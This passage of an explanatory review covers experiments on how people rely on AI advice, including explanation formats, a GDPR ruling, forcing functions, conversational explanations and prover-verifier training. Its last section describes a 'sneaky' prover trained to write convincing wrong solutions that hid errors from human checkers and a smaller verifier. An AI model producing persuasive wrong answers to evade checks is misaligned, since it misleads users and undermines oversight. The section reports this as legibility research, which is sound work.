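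In a first round, wrongly rejecting a good proposal is harder to correct than letting a weak one through, because later reviewers can still turn down the weak proposal but will probably never see the rejected one. In fraud detection, wrongly clearing a case may be the worse mistake, so a rationale that made people more cautious could be useful.

The overall rate of agreement would not reveal such a problem. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the 2026 version, screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI conditions and 54% of the time without AI. Screeners without AI never saw the recommendations, so much of the agreement in the other conditions would have happened anyway. If these rounded figures are right, rationales changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed.

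In the 2024 analysis, rationales made a difference only for subjective criteria. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. A screener can check a factual objection against the application, with or without a rationale. If GPT-4 writes that an idea is not original enough, the screener may have nothing to check that against, and a well-written argument can decide the outcome.

Lane and colleagues also tracked how much screeners clicked on the AI's recommendations. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale. When it recommended rejection on subjective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to agree with it, particularly if they had only the bare recommendation. Close reading may have caused these differences, but screeners who already disagreed with the AI's objection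 may have clicked more to find support for their own view.

Experts and community screeners responded similarly to the AI, which seems to conflict with the idea from the image-based medical experiments that expertise protects people from bad advice. But the experts in this study were people connected with MIT Solve, such as employees, sponsors or reviewers, who may know the competition well without knowing whether a particular health project would work. There was also no certain right answer, since the benchmark was other experts' opinion of the proposals, not the projects' later results.

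### A business mentor on WhatsApp

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some received an AI mentor, which ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. The researchers followed the owners' sales and profits for several months.

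On average, the mentor made no significant difference. But owners whose businesses were doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse. In the first version of the paper, from 2023, these figures were about 20% and 10%.

Otis and colleagues also changed their explanation. They first suggested that struggling owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. In a later version, they found that struggling and more successful owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. Struggling owners tended to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, while more successful owners were better at finding suggestions that suited their business.

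Generic advice of this kind can be easy to understand and follow. A shopkeeper can cut her prices the same afternoon, and it is plausible that lower prices attract customers. Whether the cut raises her profit depends on her margins. If she buys soap for 80 shillings a bar and sells it for 100, a 10% cut halves her profit on each bar, so she has to sell twice as many to earn what she did before. A mentor that included this calculation would let her check the advice against her own sales.

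The researchers randomly assigned access to the mentor, but not how successful the owners already were. The successful owners may have gained because they had better judgement, but they may also have had more savings to invest or more loyal customers. The analysis of how owners used the advice was exploratory, and the trial did not compare advice with and without reasons. Still, the later explanation resembles what happened in the medical trial, where people received both useful and poor suggestions and had trouble telling them apart.

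### A legal right to an explanation

People can usually ignore a chatbot's advice, but not a decision by a bank or phone company. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means, in case C-203/22.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her finances inadequate. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, would not give her enough information to understand the assessment, arguing that the details were a trade secret.

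The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and let her understand which of her data the system used and how. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step of the process meets this standard. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

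A company can't refuse simply by calling the information a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The bank in the earlier example could write: "We used your income, your card debt and how you pay your bills. You had 24 points and needed 30. You would have had 30 with an income of £36,000, with no card debt or with direct debits." This seems close to what the Court described. It is short, identifies the data and shows what would have changed the result. But it leaves out much of what the applicant needs to act, such as how long the present rules will apply.

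The ruling is mainly about helping people understand and contest a past decision, so it does not require advice on what to do next. The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful, since a customer given a false reason would contest the wrong thing.

The list of data may be the most useful part for a lay person. If the agency has recorded somebody else's unpaid bill under her name, she can recognise the mistake and ask for a correction without knowing anything about credit scoring.

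There is less evidence that the rest of such an explanation would help her act. The experiments on counterfactual explanations had mixed results, used imaginary cases and did not test whether people could contest a decision. A lender could test this by randomly giving refused applicants either a list of the data it used or that list plus a counterfactual. It could then record how many find an error, have a decision overturned or later get a loan they can repay.

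## Experiments with other forms of explanation

A lender running such a test could change more than the content of its explanation. It could add links to its lending rules, ask applicants to guess the reason before it tells them, or let them ask a chatbot questions. Researchers have tried similar changes on other tasks. Any of these changes can reduce overreliance just by making people follow less advice, good or bad, so researchers also have to check whether people still accept right answers.

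### Links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight two-choice factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered four correctly. Its answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

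| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. With links, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The increase for right answers was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the effects of links on acceptance of right and wrong answers was. Links improved people's decisions, though from a low base. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

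Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how accurate the AI is. Adding one raised the share of right answers that people accepted by 6.5 percentage points and the share of wrong answers they accepted by 8.7 points. If these rates held for other AIs, adding an explanation would help whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would be right about 74% of the time with both and 69% with links alone.

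Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link, and links were opened in about a quarter of the cases where they were available. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them and 19.5% for those without links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to invented or irrelevant pages might only make a wrong answer look better.

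Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so readers could have caught the mistake without looking anything up. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would put about half the continent's people in Brazil. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, but they did not test this.

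People also rated how far each response helped them decide on an answer, a measure called actionability. Explanations without links scored 5.3 out of 7 when the AI was wrong and 5.1 when it was right, so people found wrong advice just as usable. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the AI was right, 71% wanted to ask one after an answer with no explanation or links, compared with 28% after an answer with an explanation.

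### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think about it. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps with 199 American online workers. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

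Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing functions, participants saw them only after clicking a button, waiting 30 seconds, or giving their own answer. The researchers grouped these three versions for their main analysis, then compared them with each other and found no significant differences.

| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing function |
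|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People caught many more of the AI's errors with a forcing function, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%, which cancelled most of the gain because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. When the researchers also required the best replacement, the fall in overreliance (from 30% to 26%) was not statistically significant.

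Participants found the system more complex with a forcing function. They also tended to give their lowest trust and preference ratings to the designs with which they caught the most errors. The benefits were uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who gave the best full answer when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

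### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 American online workers answer questions before they saw any advice. Each person answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common. One group saw ordinary advice, which gave an answer and an argument for it. The researchers changed the advice for the other three groups:

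- A disclaimer at the end reminded people to verify the information.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words that the model had been unsure about.
- The advice argued for an answer without stating it. For the jars, it stopped just before the last calculation.

The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards the AI's number.

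| | LSAT: followed right advice | LSAT: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: followed unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, leaving out the answer significantly reduced overreliance, and so did highlighting, but people also seem to have followed less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed (p = 0.04). That result is fragile, because it was one of many comparisons and the disclaimer brought no such improvement with the jars.

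None of the changes made people significantly more accurate. On the five-option LSAT questions, people's first answers were right only 36% of the time, so those who rejected wrong advice usually kept a wrong answer of their own.

The disclaimer was identical on every piece of advice, so it could not help people identify bad advice. It could work only by prompting people to check the advice. It took almost no extra time to read, but Bo and colleagues expect that people who see it every day may learn to ignore it.

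Highlighting, by contrast, was specific but hard to interpret. Red marked words the model had given a probability below about 37%, and pink marked those between about 37% and 61%. A low probability can mean uncertainty about a fact, but it can also mean that several other words would have fitted the sentence equally well. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice less accurate and less helpful, and said it gave them less confidence.

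Leaving out the answer did the most harm. In the jar task, people given advice without the answer spent nearly twice as long on it as people given ordinary advice, relative to the time they had taken over their first answer. Many ignored it altogether, and the share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. If people drop good advice because they have to do one calculation themselves, a chatbot that leaves its user to work out the last step is probably less useful too. Bo and colleagues did not test the reverse change, turning vague advice into a list of explicit steps and conditions.

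*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on mistakes made by companies' AI advisers, cites this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. But the experiment did not measure awareness directly, and all three changes affected behaviour in at least one task. The results better fit the review's other conclusion, that making advice harder to accept can reduce reliance without helping people tell good advice from bad.

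People's confidence was little use as a sign that they had made a mistake. Across all the groups, it rose more after a wrong choice about whether to follow the LSAT advice than after a right one.

### Explaining why a likely alternative is wrong

Someone who disagrees with an AI may want to know why its answer is better than their own. A contrastive explanation compares the AI's answer with a specific alternative. The dual explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment instead gave reasons for and against a single answer.

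Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for invented characters. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends Pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of Pilates, including that it is low-intensity and that Natalie can do it indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

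To find the alternative, the researchers trained a second model on choices that other lay people had made without help. A program listed the differences between that model's prediction and the AI's recommendation, and GPT-4 turned the list into prose.

The 628 participants chose exercises for five characters on their own, 14 with the AI's help, and another five on their own. The AI was right about ten of the 14.

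| Help with the 14 characters | Accuracy with help | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People learned more from contrastive explanations with a predicted answer than from ordinary explanations. They scored higher when tested alone afterwards (p = 0.02), but by less than half a question out of five. The test followed immediately, so how long the benefit lasts is unknown. People whose explanations used a randomly chosen alternative instead of the predicted answer scored lower, at 41%. This suggests that the choice of alternative matters, but the difference could still be chance (p = 0.09).

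The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI help. This probably made AI help look somewhat better than it was, but it should not have favoured one kind of explanation over another.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance or improve decisions made with the AI's help, but the experiment's design made both benefits unlikely. Whenever the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that lay people most often chose by mistake, and the explanation compared this with an even worse one, so participants read about two wrong answers. In a real system, the alternative would sometimes be the right answer, and a reader might then notice that it suited Natalie better.

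One group gave an answer first and then read why the AI's answer was better. Answering first should have worked as a forcing function, but this group followed wrong advice as often as the other groups did. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that criticism of a person's own choice is especially persuasive. The group also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw contrastive explanations before deciding. However, feeling competent was unrelated to learning across the groups with AI help.

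A contrastive explanation for the woman with the headache might read: "You may think this is a migraine because bright lights hurt. Migraine pain usually builds up gradually, but yours began suddenly, so call 999." It would address her likely mistake and give her something to remember for next time. She could check that her headache began suddenly, but she would have to trust the chatbot's claim about migraines or look it up.

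### Asking the system questions

Conversation might help because people can ask about whatever they don't understand. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants saw 11 facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history, and made a decision. They then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision.

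One group saw only the prediction. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for trying out different details. One of these groups used a dashboard with tabs. Two used a simple chatbot with buttons and menus, one of which steered people towards the three facts they had considered most important. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4 chatbot.

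| Shown with the AI's prediction | Accuracy | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Simple chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Simple chatbot, steered by the person's reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

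The middle columns count only cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI. All the explanations made people much less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. The simple chatbot also led people to accept significantly more of the AI's correct predictions than with no explanation. Because the gains and losses largely cancelled out, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group would have been more accurate if it had always followed the AI.

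The GPT-4 chatbot had the worst result. People who used it spent almost three times as long on the study as people without explanations, but their accuracy was only one point higher. They also kept only 11% of the right answers that the AI disputed. The 11% figure is rough, because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten loans, so each person had at most three chances to reject wrong advice. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after planning the rest of the experiment.

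The dashboard and simple chatbots produced no significant differences in people's understanding of the AI. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot were significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the facts that had mattered most to the AI. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the conversational interface gave people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did.

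He and colleagues blame the illusion of explanatory depth, since a pleasant conversation can leave people feeling that they understand more than they do, but they did not measure the illusion directly. A simpler reason is that all five kinds of explanation described how the AI had reached its prediction, and people can't tell from an applicant's SHAP scores whether the prediction is right. They could ask as many questions as they liked, but the answers wouldn't let them check the prediction.

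### Training a model to write checkable solutions

All these experiments changed how people received an explanation from an existing model. Developers can also train the model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with primary-school mathematics problems. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any mistakes.

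They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main experiments the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The game ran in rounds, each with two stages:

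1. The verifier learned to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover wrote new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that did.

In the version that worked best, the reward depended on how far the verifier's score was above the average for that problem. Suppose two solutions both score 2 points above average, one right and one wrong. In the helpful role, the right one earns 2 and the wrong one loses 2. The sneaky role reverses these rewards. Any solution that scores below average, right or wrong, loses 1, so the prover always has a reason to be convincing.

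The sneaky role trains the verifier on errors that are hard to see. Without it, a prover could score highly with features that only look like good mathematics. As the verifier gets better at rejecting convincing mistakes, the helpful prover has to write solutions that pass closer checking.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they could check its solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover had become much better at mathematics. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that a developer might avoid it by letting the model reason in any form and then write a separate, readable proof.

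The sneaky prover became better at hiding its mistakes from people as well as from the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot study behind this finding as potentially flawed, but the finding points to a risk, because the training also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions.

Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the one in the main experiments. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that different settings might have fixed either problem.

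The method may be hard to extend to advice. It requires many problems with known right answers, which are much scarcer for decisions about where to seek care than for arithmetic. A solution to a primary-school problem also contains nearly everything a reader needs to check it. But if a chatbot falsely writes that migraines often reach full strength within seconds, the woman with the headache could follow every step of its argument and still be unable to find the mistake.
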